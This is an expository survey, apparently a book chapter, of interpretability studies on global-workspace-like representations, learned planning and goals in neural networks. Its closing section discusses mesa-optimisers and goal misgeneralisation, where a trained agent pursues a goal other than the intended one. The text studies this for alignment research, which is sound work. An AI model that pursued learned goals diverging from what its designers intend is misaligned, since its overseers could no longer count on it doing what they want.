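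Even with a complete vocabulary, the lens would leave out structure. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them, and a list with "girl", "John" and "loves" would be the same whether the girl loved John or John loved the girl. If the model binds concepts together in its workspace, the lens can't show how. Some lists also make no sense to the people reading them, either because the method is noisy or because they don't recognise what the list represents.

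The edges of the workspace are also uncertain. The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues set the upper boundary partly after seeing the results, and they have no principled way to separate a concept the model is working with from a word it is about to say. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. The contents change with the task, which suggests some kind of selection, but nobody has yet traced the circuit responsible.

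## How far the J-space is a workspace, and whether other architectures have one

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the J-space experiments. In July 2026, four of them, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, distinguished three claims that people might be making when they say that a language model has a global workspace, and ordered them from weakest to strongest.

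| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, while most are not | Edits to these representations change reports and reasoning but not routine processing | Strong |
| **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole | They compete for entry, shape what enters next and act through shared mechanisms | Suggestive |
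| **Workspace as the theory describes it:** the stream also connects specialised modules | Separate modules exist, and all of them receive the same contents | Little |

The evidence for a privileged set comes from the swaps and ablations described earlier. Most of the swaps changed one concept at a time, so they can't show whether the concepts belong together. If a model used one group of circuits for the concepts it needs in arithmetic and another, with nothing in common with the first, for those it needs in fiction, every swap could still succeed.

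Butlin, Shiller and colleagues see three signs of a unified stream, none of them conclusive.

- Only a few J-lens directions are active at once, which suggests limited room. But the lens counts tokens, not concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a direction, although a workspace might hold a single concept of a dog.
- In mental arithmetic, one intermediate result leads to the next. This shows that some contents affect later ones, but not that the contents as a whole influence what enters.
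- Some attention heads copy J-lens directions especially well. The published scores are averages, so these heads may carry only parts of the J-space.

They also worry that the lens itself produces some of the evidence, because it selects influential directions. These directions could have their effects through unrelated mechanisms. A fairer comparison would use equally influential directions found without the lens.

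This worry applies mainly to the measurements of broadcast. It doesn't explain why swapping the Spanish direction for the French one changed Claude's answer about the language of a passage but left it writing fluent Spanish. If the direction were simply influential, we would expect the swap to disturb the writing too.

The evidence is weakest for the strongest claim, because nobody has shown that the J-space connects separate modules. If a model instead consists of many overlapping circuits, it isn't clear what "global" broadcast would mean, since many circuits would neither receive the workspace's contents nor belong to a module that did. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues add that a workspace serving neatly separated modules may be an idealised picture even of the human brain.

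### What Dehaene and Naccache find missing

Dehaene and Naccache are more willing to call the J-space an analogue of the human workspace. They are impressed that it emerged during training, whereas other researchers have built workspaces into their systems. They expect the brain's workspace to rely on specialised neurons with long connections, while the J-space is spread over ordinary units. They regard this difference as an implementation detail that matters little to whether a machine can have a workspace.

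They are less satisfied with the evidence for ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. About a quarter of a second after a person sees something, brain activity either amplifies itself and spreads widely or dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus can have either effect. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* proposes showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If the model has ignition, early layers should respond more and more strongly, while the J-space should switch on suddenly at a certain contrast. Near that contrast, repeated runs should split into those where the J-space switches on and those where it doesn't. A model with fixed weights normally computes the same activations from the same input, so experimenters would have to add some noise.

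In the blended-country experiment, which Anthropic added after Dehaene and Naccache's first draft, Claude's middle layers switched abruptly from one country to the other as the blend changed. This is partial evidence for a workspace, because it shows a choice between two strong candidates rather than a weak signal crossing a threshold. Another added experiment found that holding a concept in mind made Claude moderately worse at arithmetic, as expected if the two tasks compete for limited capacity. Dehaene and Naccache still consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. The J-space's capacity also seemed high to them at first, but the later count of about six ideas is closer to the capacity of human working memory.

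For Dehaene and Naccache, the largest difference between a transformer and the brain is that a transformer has almost no activity of its own. Loops in the brain can sustain a thought without new input, and the brain stays active at rest. A transformer computes only when it receives a token. They suggest that the two stand-ins for recurrence discussed earlier, the model's depth and the tokens it writes, may partly make up for this. When Anthropic asked Claude to talk to itself with no other task, Claude produced a stream of words, and ablating the J-space disrupted it. But the stream ends when the software stops running the model.

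### Tests borrowed from neuroscience

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests that researchers use on people, and Anthropic adapted some of them. One is based on the finding that people can learn to associate two stimuli without awareness if the stimuli overlap, but need awareness if they are a second or two apart. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last. For example, a sequence beginning with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two words were adjacent.

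Another test examined deliberate avoidance. Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens direction for the implied country from late workspace layers made Claude less likely to name that country under either instruction. Removing it from early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country when told to, but made Claude about five times as likely to name it when told to name a different one.

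This result also helps address the worry about selection. The lens picks the "France" direction because strengthening it makes the model more likely to say "France". But removing it from the early layers made Claude say "France" more often when it was supposed to avoid the word. Those layers evidently use the direction for control as well as speech.

### A more cautious reading: working memory

Nanda believes models have what he calls a cognitive space, where they keep intermediate results during a forward pass. He compares it to working memory and takes no firm position on whether it is a global workspace. He argues that a model calculating (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass must represent 7 somewhere between the input and the answer, and the residual stream carries information between layers. Together with his point that shared directions are efficient, this is good reason to expect shared storage,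 but not to expect information to enter it suddenly or compete for a few places.

Nanda also considered whether some apparent reasoning steps are real. When a model names the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction and get Paris without first identifying France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. In Claude's workspace layers, swapping the country worked considerably better, so he thinks this explanation is unlikely there.

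Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to replicate the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over 25 prompts, and got mixed results.

- Swapping concepts changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but weakly.
- Asking the model to hold a concept in mind while copying text had moderate success.
- The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated.
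- On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related.
- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of errors in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities.

The replication therefore supports shared, readable concepts in Qwen more strongly than it supports chains of reasoning.

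It also found, unexpectedly, that single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the J-lens lists when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". In one selected example, when the experimenters steered it away from these tokens, it described the nutritional benefits of eggs instead. Ablating the tokens had little effect, and Nanda calls the finding preliminary. He suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar representations, which the lens can't show because the phrases take several tokens.

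### Transformers that reuse their layers

If a workspace needs recurrence, architectures with loops should have an advantage. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested two models that apply the same layers repeatedly within one forward pass. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and its training rewarded good predictions at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters, repeated a four-layer core sixteen times in these tests, and its training scored only the final output. Wang and Reid compared them with Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 64 separate layers. They treated every repetition as a new layer when calculating the lens, much as the unfolding argument turns a recurrent network into a feedforward one.

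| Test | Qwen 3.6 27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped-in concept enters the top five answers | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Answer follows a swap of an unspoken step | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One kind of swap works across several questions | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Newly injected concept becomes the top answer | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| Words from a list that the lens can read | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Qwen did much better on unspoken steps here than in Nanda's replication, which supports his suspicion about the questions. Huginn's low scores partly reflect its limited ability, since it answered only 28 per cent of the original two-step questions correctly.

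Ouro seems to rebuild its workspace in every loop. On the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the first loop contained only words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and stayed readable in the later ones, but a linear lens could not carry it from one loop to the next. The next loop could encode the concept differently, so the lens's failure alone doesn't prove that Ouro discards it.

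The swaps are stronger evidence. Editing loops two to four changed the answer as intended in 38 per cent of trials, while editing only the second loop did so in 21 per cent. When editing only the second loop failed, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of that loop, then fell to 44th by the end of the fourth while the original answer returned to first. Ouro could also recover from a small deletion. Removing one concept's direction from the second loop left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing ten left only 6.

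In Huginn, a concept that appeared by the second or third repetition of its loop could stay readable through all sixteen. This looks like the sustained activity that Dehaene and Naccache found missing in ordinary transformers. But Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying the prompt halfway through, the correct answer fell from about 11th place to 2,749th within one repetition, and soon reached chance level. When they replaced it partway through with the encoding of another prompt, Huginn gave the other prompt's answer in all 30 tests. The model was continually recomputing the concept from its input rather than maintaining it. So a loop in the architecture isn't enough to produce self-sustaining activity.

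### Models with a recurrent state

Mamba models have no attention heads. Each layer, or block, instead keeps a recurrent state that it updates at every token. In simplified form,

$$s_t=A_ts_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_ts_t+D_tx_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the block's input at the current token, $s_t$ is its state and $y_t$ is its output. The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state remains, and $B_t$ determines what the new token adds. A Mamba model has a tighter bottleneck on information from earlier tokens than an ordinary transformer, because it has to compress everything it keeps into a state of fixed size, while a transformer can attend to any earlier position. Mamba models also have a residual stream, so a workspace could be in the stream, the state or both.

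In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted lenses to both the residual stream and the recurrent state in three generations of Mamba, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They used six kinds of task with known intermediate concepts and scored each lens from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked those concepts. For Mamba-2, the state was more readable than the stream on all six. On questions with several steps, the stream scored 0.475, the state 0.557 and the two together 0.679. On arithmetic with several operations, the scores were 0.460, 0.795 and 0.807. Rhymes were hard to read in either place, with a combined score of only 0.114.

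One prompt said that the US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with a certain country. The word "Seattle" wasn't in the prompt, but in one block of Mamba-2 the state lens ranked it first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" appeared, dropped out of the top 100 while the model processed "its northern border", and then returned. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" was readable in the stream and never in the state.

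The state also kept more of a long list readable. As the models read 80 words, the state lens found an average of 7.5 earlier words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3. The residual lens found 2.1 in Pythia, a transformer of similar size. These counts depend on how much of the model the lens covers, so they don't measure total memory. When the researchers extended the lens from a few of Mamba-1's blocks to nearly all of them, the count rose from 0.3 to 7.5 without any change to the model.

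There is much less evidence that Mamba models use what the lens finds. Removing ten J-lens directions from Mamba-2's state at each point left all 37 of its correct answers unchanged. Doing the same in the residual stream left 22 of the 37 unchanged, but a control that removed ordinary coordinates of similar variance left no more than that. Swapping an unspoken step produced the intended new answer in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials in each Mamba model. It did so in 5 trials in Pythia, a transformer, so the weak result is probably not due to Mamba's lack of attention. Another way of editing Mamba-3's state produced the intended answer in 19 trials.

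Wang and Reid could make the models name a concept much more easily than reason with it. They developed an edit that always pushes towards the new concept, even where the original swap would push away from it. It put the new concept among Mamba-2's top five answers in 333 of 335 trials, up from 114. But on two-step questions, the models often just named the new concept. If a question asks for a scientist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer is "Isaac", but a model might say "Newton". In Claude, the same representations served both report and reasoning. Wang and Reid's results show that an edit can control a model's reports without controlling its reasoning, so verbal report alone is weak evidence of a workspace.

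### Measuring sudden entry

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tried to measure ignition in August 2026 by training probes at every layer of twelve models. The probes predicted properties such as whether a sentence was grammatical, while the experiment hid varying amounts of the input. Rahbar then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy at each layer $\ell$:

$$f(\ell)=y_{\min}+\frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}.$$

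The index is $\beta$, the steepness of the curve around its midpoint $\ell_0$. It averaged 130.0 in ordinary transformers, 111.0 in Huginn and 68.7 in two Mamba models. Shuffling the labels lowered the average from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index responds to real linguistic information.

Rahbar's index doesn't test the threshold that Dehaene and Naccache described, though, because it measures how suddenly accuracy rises with depth, not how the model responds to a stronger stimulus. Accuracy could jump simply because one layer computes the property. Rahbar predicted that clearer inputs would produce steeper curves, but they didn't do so consistently. Three of four advance predictions were not confirmed, including that larger models would have steeper curves. Huginn also scored below ordinary transformers, not above them, although its index rose to 234.8 when Rahbar measured across repetitions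 instead of layers.

The numbers are also shaky. About 23 per cent of the fits hit an upper limit of 300. Excluding those, the averages were 77.2 for ordinary transformers and 36.4 for Mamba, so the difference remained. But the original Mamba average of 68.7 is lower than the figures for both Mamba models, 111.5 and 78.9. By Rahbar's formula, the main part of the rise takes $4.39/\beta$ layers. Indexes of 68.7 and 130 would both mean a transition much narrower than one layer, so probes placed at whole layers can't distinguish them.

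Wang and Reid used a measure closer to the blended-country experiment. A smaller width on this measure means a more sudden switch. The width was 0.10 for Qwen and 0.55 for Ouro. For Huginn, they report both 0.76 and no transition within the readable range. Their Mamba study found residual-stream widths of 0.30 for Mamba-1, 0.23 for Mamba-2 and 0.94 for Mamba-3, compared with 0.41 for Pythia. Two of the three Mamba models switched more suddenly than a transformer of similar size, contrary to the order in Rahbar's results. There is no good evidence yet that attention produces sudden entry or that Mamba models lack it.

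### What recurs and what depends on the design

Every architecture tested has readable intermediate concepts, and editing them changes at least some of the models' output. The evidence that these concepts form a privileged set is strongest for Claude, where the same concepts also affected flexible reasoning. The results for Ouro are similar but weaker, and those for Mamba are weaker still. None of these studies shows a workspace serving separate modules.

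A model's design clearly affects where researchers can find and change its contents. They have to keep editing Ouro through its remaining loops and follow Huginn with lenses that work over about two repetitions. In Mamba, they have to look at both the residual stream and the state, because a lens fitted only to the stream would miss much of what the model keeps.

Architecture is a less reliable guide to whether a model can name a newly injected concept. Claude usually could and Qwen could not, although both are ordinary transformers. Wang and Reid first linked Ouro's success to its training at the end of every loop. But Mamba-3, which had no such loops, named 49 of 101 concepts when they were injected into its recurrent state, while Mamba-1 named none. Nemotron 3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention, named 93 of 99. In these tests the experimenters supplied the words "Yes, I detect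 an injected thought", so the models had to name the concept but did not have to detect the injection.

Training can also change a model's workspace properties without changing its design. After further training on worked reasoning, Ouro's ignition width fell from 0.55 to 0.20. Before that training, the name of a passage's language was somewhat more readable when the task required it, but afterwards this difference disappeared. Getting the full effect still required editing every remaining loop, which succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for editing the second loop alone.

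Negative results need care because the lens detects only content that affects a model's output and may miss a concept that a model holds without using. In the looped-transformer study, researchers asked the three models to bring to mind a concept from a category, and the lens found no such concept in any of them. The concept could have been absent or just unused. The models differ in size, training data and ability as well as architecture. To find out which differences come from architecture, researchers would need to train matched models that differ in only one respect, such as whether each loop receives the input again.

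## Planning that is built in and planning that is learned

The workspace experiments mostly concern information that a prompt already implies, such as which animal spins webs. Planning concerns possible futures and requires some way of choosing between them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition, under which a system plans if it meets three conditions.

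1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does now.

Suppose a robot with a map has to choose between two corridors. The left one is shorter, but a locked door blocks it near the far end. A robot that plans represents both routes, predicts that the left one ends at the door, and goes right. If someone unlocks the door and updates the map, this robot should go left, even though nothing near the fork has changed. A robot with the memorised rule "go right at this fork" also goes right while the door is locked, but it keeps going right after the door is unlocked.

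Information about future outputs isn't enough to show planning either. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read several future outputs from the model's activations, but the task requires no planning. A successful probe for a future action is therefore evidence for the first condition at most.

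### Search in the design

Some systems plan because engineers wrote the planning procedure. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how this works in Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine that follows the same approach. Its network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game.

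1. The search starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't seen.
2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The search passes the evaluation back along the path and updates its estimate for each move on the way.
4. After many repetitions, the engine plays the move it has explored most.

Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 0.7 to a safe capture and 0.2 to a sacrifice. The search explores the capture first. If the positions that follow the sacrifice turn out to be much better, the search explores them more and more, and the engine eventually plays the sacrifice. This process meets all three conditions.

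AlphaZero knows the rules of the game, so it can work out the position after any move. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, has to learn a substitute for the rules. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as evidence that a model can be useful for planning without predicting what the agent will see. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe its three learned functions:

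$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^{k-1}),\qquad (\pi^k,v^k)=f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$. The function $g$ predicts the reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state $s^k$ for an imagined action $a^{k-1}$, and $f$ computes a policy $\pi^k$ and a value $v^k$ from $s^k$. The tree search runs on these imagined states.

MuZero's search is ordinary code that calls the network many times, much as a scaffold does. The code runs the search whatever the network's weights are, so MuZero is an exception to the rule that a design can't show that a system has a capacity. But the search is useful only if the network has learned. With random weights, MuZero would be searching through states that had nothing to do with the game.

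### How much the search contributes

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search contributed to MuZero's performance on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, two Atari games and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. MuZero uses search to compute the targets its policy learns from, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. The researchers removed these uses separately. In the table, scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 per cent and the full system gets 100 per cent.

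| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Learning targets only | 68.5% |
| Actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and actions after training | 100% |

Even the first version did some planning, because it looked one step ahead when it computed its learning targets. Most of the benefit came from searching during training. After training, search made a large difference in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but only a small one elsewhere. The search during training didn't usually need to be deep, since trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

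MuZero searches before every move, as a diagram of it shows, but this doesn't mean that the search explains every move. On most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tested, the policy network did almost as well without search. They suggest that many of the tasks may not require much reasoning. The policy network may instead have learned to do some planning itself, and scores alone can't rule that out.

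### A Sokoban player with no planner

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding success. The system was "model-free", meaning it had no search and no explicit model of the game. Its architecture, DRC, keeps a grid of activations that matches the board. In the main version, three recurrent layers run three times before each move.

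Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They preferred to judge planning by three behavioural signs: generalising to new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time. DRC solved 99 per cent of the test levels, compared with between 56 and 84 per cent for three networks whose designs imitate planning algorithms. Making DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start helped it solve about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid did not benefit from waiting.

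An ordinary feedforward network also solved 96 per cent of the levels, so the scores don't show how DRC solves the puzzles. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside a DRC network. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the picture of the board. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

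The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan in levels they designed with a short and a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and added the direction for the long route's first step where that route began.

| Intervention in the last layer | With the probe's directions | With random directions |
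|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Make it push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely, and the box intervention worked less often in earlier layers (56.2 per cent in the first). Still, the interventions are good evidence that the represented routes influence the agent's moves.

Bush and colleagues also explained the benefit of waiting. When the agent stood still for five steps, its network ran fifteen more times, and the decoded plan matched the agent's eventual moves increasingly well. They compared copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training and found that those with more readable plans gained more from extra time. All the copies had the same architecture, so the planning must have come from training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that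 the benefit of waiting appeared within 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, probably because the agent had learned to solve the medium levels without waiting.

The evidence for evaluation was weaker. In some levels, the arrows first traced an appealing but impossible route and then changed to a longer one that worked. These were selected examples, and they didn't show what made the route change.

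### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the missing mechanism in the weights of another DRC network. Its activations consist of 96 channels, each a grid laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. The network builds routes in these channels using kernels, small blocks of weights that it applies at every square.

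1. Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent by starting short pieces of route beside them.
2. Other kernels extend the pieces, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The kernels that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it and erase it.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

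Suppose a box could go right or down, and the route to the right runs into a wall after three squares. The wall produces a negative number at the third square, and this negative value spreads back to the second square and then the first. This weakens the route to the right, so the agent pushes the box down. A predicted consequence three squares away has changed what the agent does now, as the second and third conditions require.

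Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Editing the channels for box and agent movement produced a chosen alternative action in 88.1 per cent of trials. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active after Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which the routes suppress each other. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had been trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more trained networks.

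The network evaluates routes crudely. A route's strength doesn't reflect its length, even though each step reduces the agent's reward. The network usually picks shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

The architecture helps here because its grid of activations and repeated local operations suit a puzzle about moving through a grid. But other designs can support planning. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of it in a feedforward network trained on Sokoban.

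### Looking ahead in a chess network

Leela normally uses tree search, but its policy network can choose a move by itself in one forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, turned off the search and tested whether the network considers future moves. They used 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

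Jenner and colleagues slightly changed a position in a way that altered the strong network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential unrelated square reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

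They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the head's single attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

This shows that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but not that it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with two good lines. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was only slightly readable and seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, which has to fit into 15 layers. The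 mechanism also depended on the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent's reply was a capture on the square of the first move.

The network may look ahead successfully and still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output didn't. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller on the unsolved puzzles. Most of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

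Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered the solutions to 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had previously failed, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved. The full engine also found the missing moves with enough tree search, so the built-in planner can correct the network when a learned habit overrides the network's own look-ahead.

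Finding a look-ahead circuit therefore isn't enough to predict the network's move. The network may still be planning, though, since the third condition requires a plan to influence the choice, not to decide it every time.

### Words chosen in advance

A language model's design has no search and no separate place for possible futures. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for saying that such a model plans a word. The first is forward planning, in which a representation of the word causes the model to write it later. The second is backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

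The best-known evidence comes from rhymes. As Hanna and Ameisen recount, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line, and changing that feature altered both the last word and the words leading up to it.

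The J-lens gave a similar result in 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The planned rhyme influenced the word before it, but this was one example, and the reported change covered only the last two words.

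Other models seem to encode the rhyme early without using it to choose the words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line. The probes worked better at the line break than at the first word of the new line, by 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 0.38 in the largest. This shows where probes can read information about the rhyme, but not whether that information affects the words before the rhyme.

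Hanna and Ameisen tested that in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme while it wrote the second line, and the larger models used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. To see whether the rest of the line prepared for that rhyme, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, then had the model complete each one while steering it towards the new rhyme again. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered line prepared for it no better than the original did. In most cases, the model seemed to retrieve the first line's sound only near the end of the second line, and then select a word that fitted.

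The same models could plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to select "accountant" before it writes "an". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun that were active before the article. Turning them off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely where the model had failed. The effect was much weaker when they kept all other features fixed, so the noun's features must act partly through other features that influence the article.

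Size may explain some of the difference between Claude and Qwen. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the model always receives the correct previous words rather than its own. Reinforcement learning might encourage more planning because it makes a model continue from its own words, but they didn't test this.

These results show that a future word can guide earlier ones, at least over short distances, but not that a model considers several words and evaluates where each would lead. The second condition therefore remains untested for rhymes.

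### Search or a store of heuristics

These networks may instead have learned a huge number of heuristics, rules that respond to familiar features of a situation. A chess network could recognise a common pattern of sacrifice and checkmate as a whole, including its third move. A language model could have learned that "night" goes with "light" and that "light" often follows "morning". Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm.

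A heuristic can pass both probing and patching tests, because it can represent a future action and use it to choose the present one. Good scores on new puzzles don't rule out a heuristic either, if the puzzles combine familiar patterns.

Search can also depend on heuristics or be built from them. MuZero's tree search uses the policy's learned preferences to decide what to explore. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries moves without that guidance, performance collapsed. In the Sokoban network, each kernel applies a simple local rule. Together the rules amount to search because each one works on the results of the others, so the network can assemble routes it has never seen and reject those that fail.

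The most informative experiment would change the predicted outcome of one option without changing anything near the present choice, as unlocking the distant door does for the robot. If the network searches, the change should travel back through the intermediate steps and make the network switch to whichever option is now best, even with unfamiliar combinations of moves. Blocking any of those steps should prevent the switch. If the network relies on separate heuristics, it should switch only when the change matches a pattern it has learned.

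The Sokoban results come closest to passing this test. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how an obstacle's effect moves back along a route, and strengthening the weights that carry this effect let the network handle much longer routes than those in its training. In Leela, researchers have found a path from the third move back to the first and some evidence of alternative lines. The missing step is to change the network's assessment of the position after the third move, for instance from checkmate to an escape, and see whether the network chooses a different first move.

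In a language model, the experimenters would first have to find two candidate rhymes active at the same time. They could then make one a worse ending, without changing the representation of either word, and check whether the model starts preparing for the other. Swapping "fight" for "light" doesn't test this, because the experimenters choose the word themselves.

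## Goals, agency and the system that has them

A planning mechanism can serve many different goals. The Sokoban network builds routes backwards from whatever squares it represents as targets, so the same weights could presumably push boxes into corners if something else in the network marked the corners as targets. We can therefore find out how a network plans without learning what it plans for. People also use the word "goal" for three things that can differ.

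- The **training objective** is the quantity that training tries to raise or lower, such as a reward or the error in predicting the next token.
- The **intended goal** is what the designers want the finished system to do.
- The **learned goal** is an outcome that the trained network represents and that steers its choices.

Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes between being optimised for something, which is true of every AI system, and optimising for something, which may not be. Training searches for weights that do well, so the paper calls the learning algorithm the base optimiser. An image classifier is produced by such a search but doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture. The paper calls a trained network that runs its own optimisation algorithm a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the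 base optimiser's, and the paper calls the problem of making the two match inner alignment.

### A coin and the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the gap in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and often missed the coin.

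An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end both earn 10 in every training level, so the reward could not have distinguished the two goals. Suppose instead that one level in ten has its coin somewhere in the middle. The agent that seeks the coin still averages 10, but the other averages 9 if it misses those coins, so training can now favour seeking the coin.

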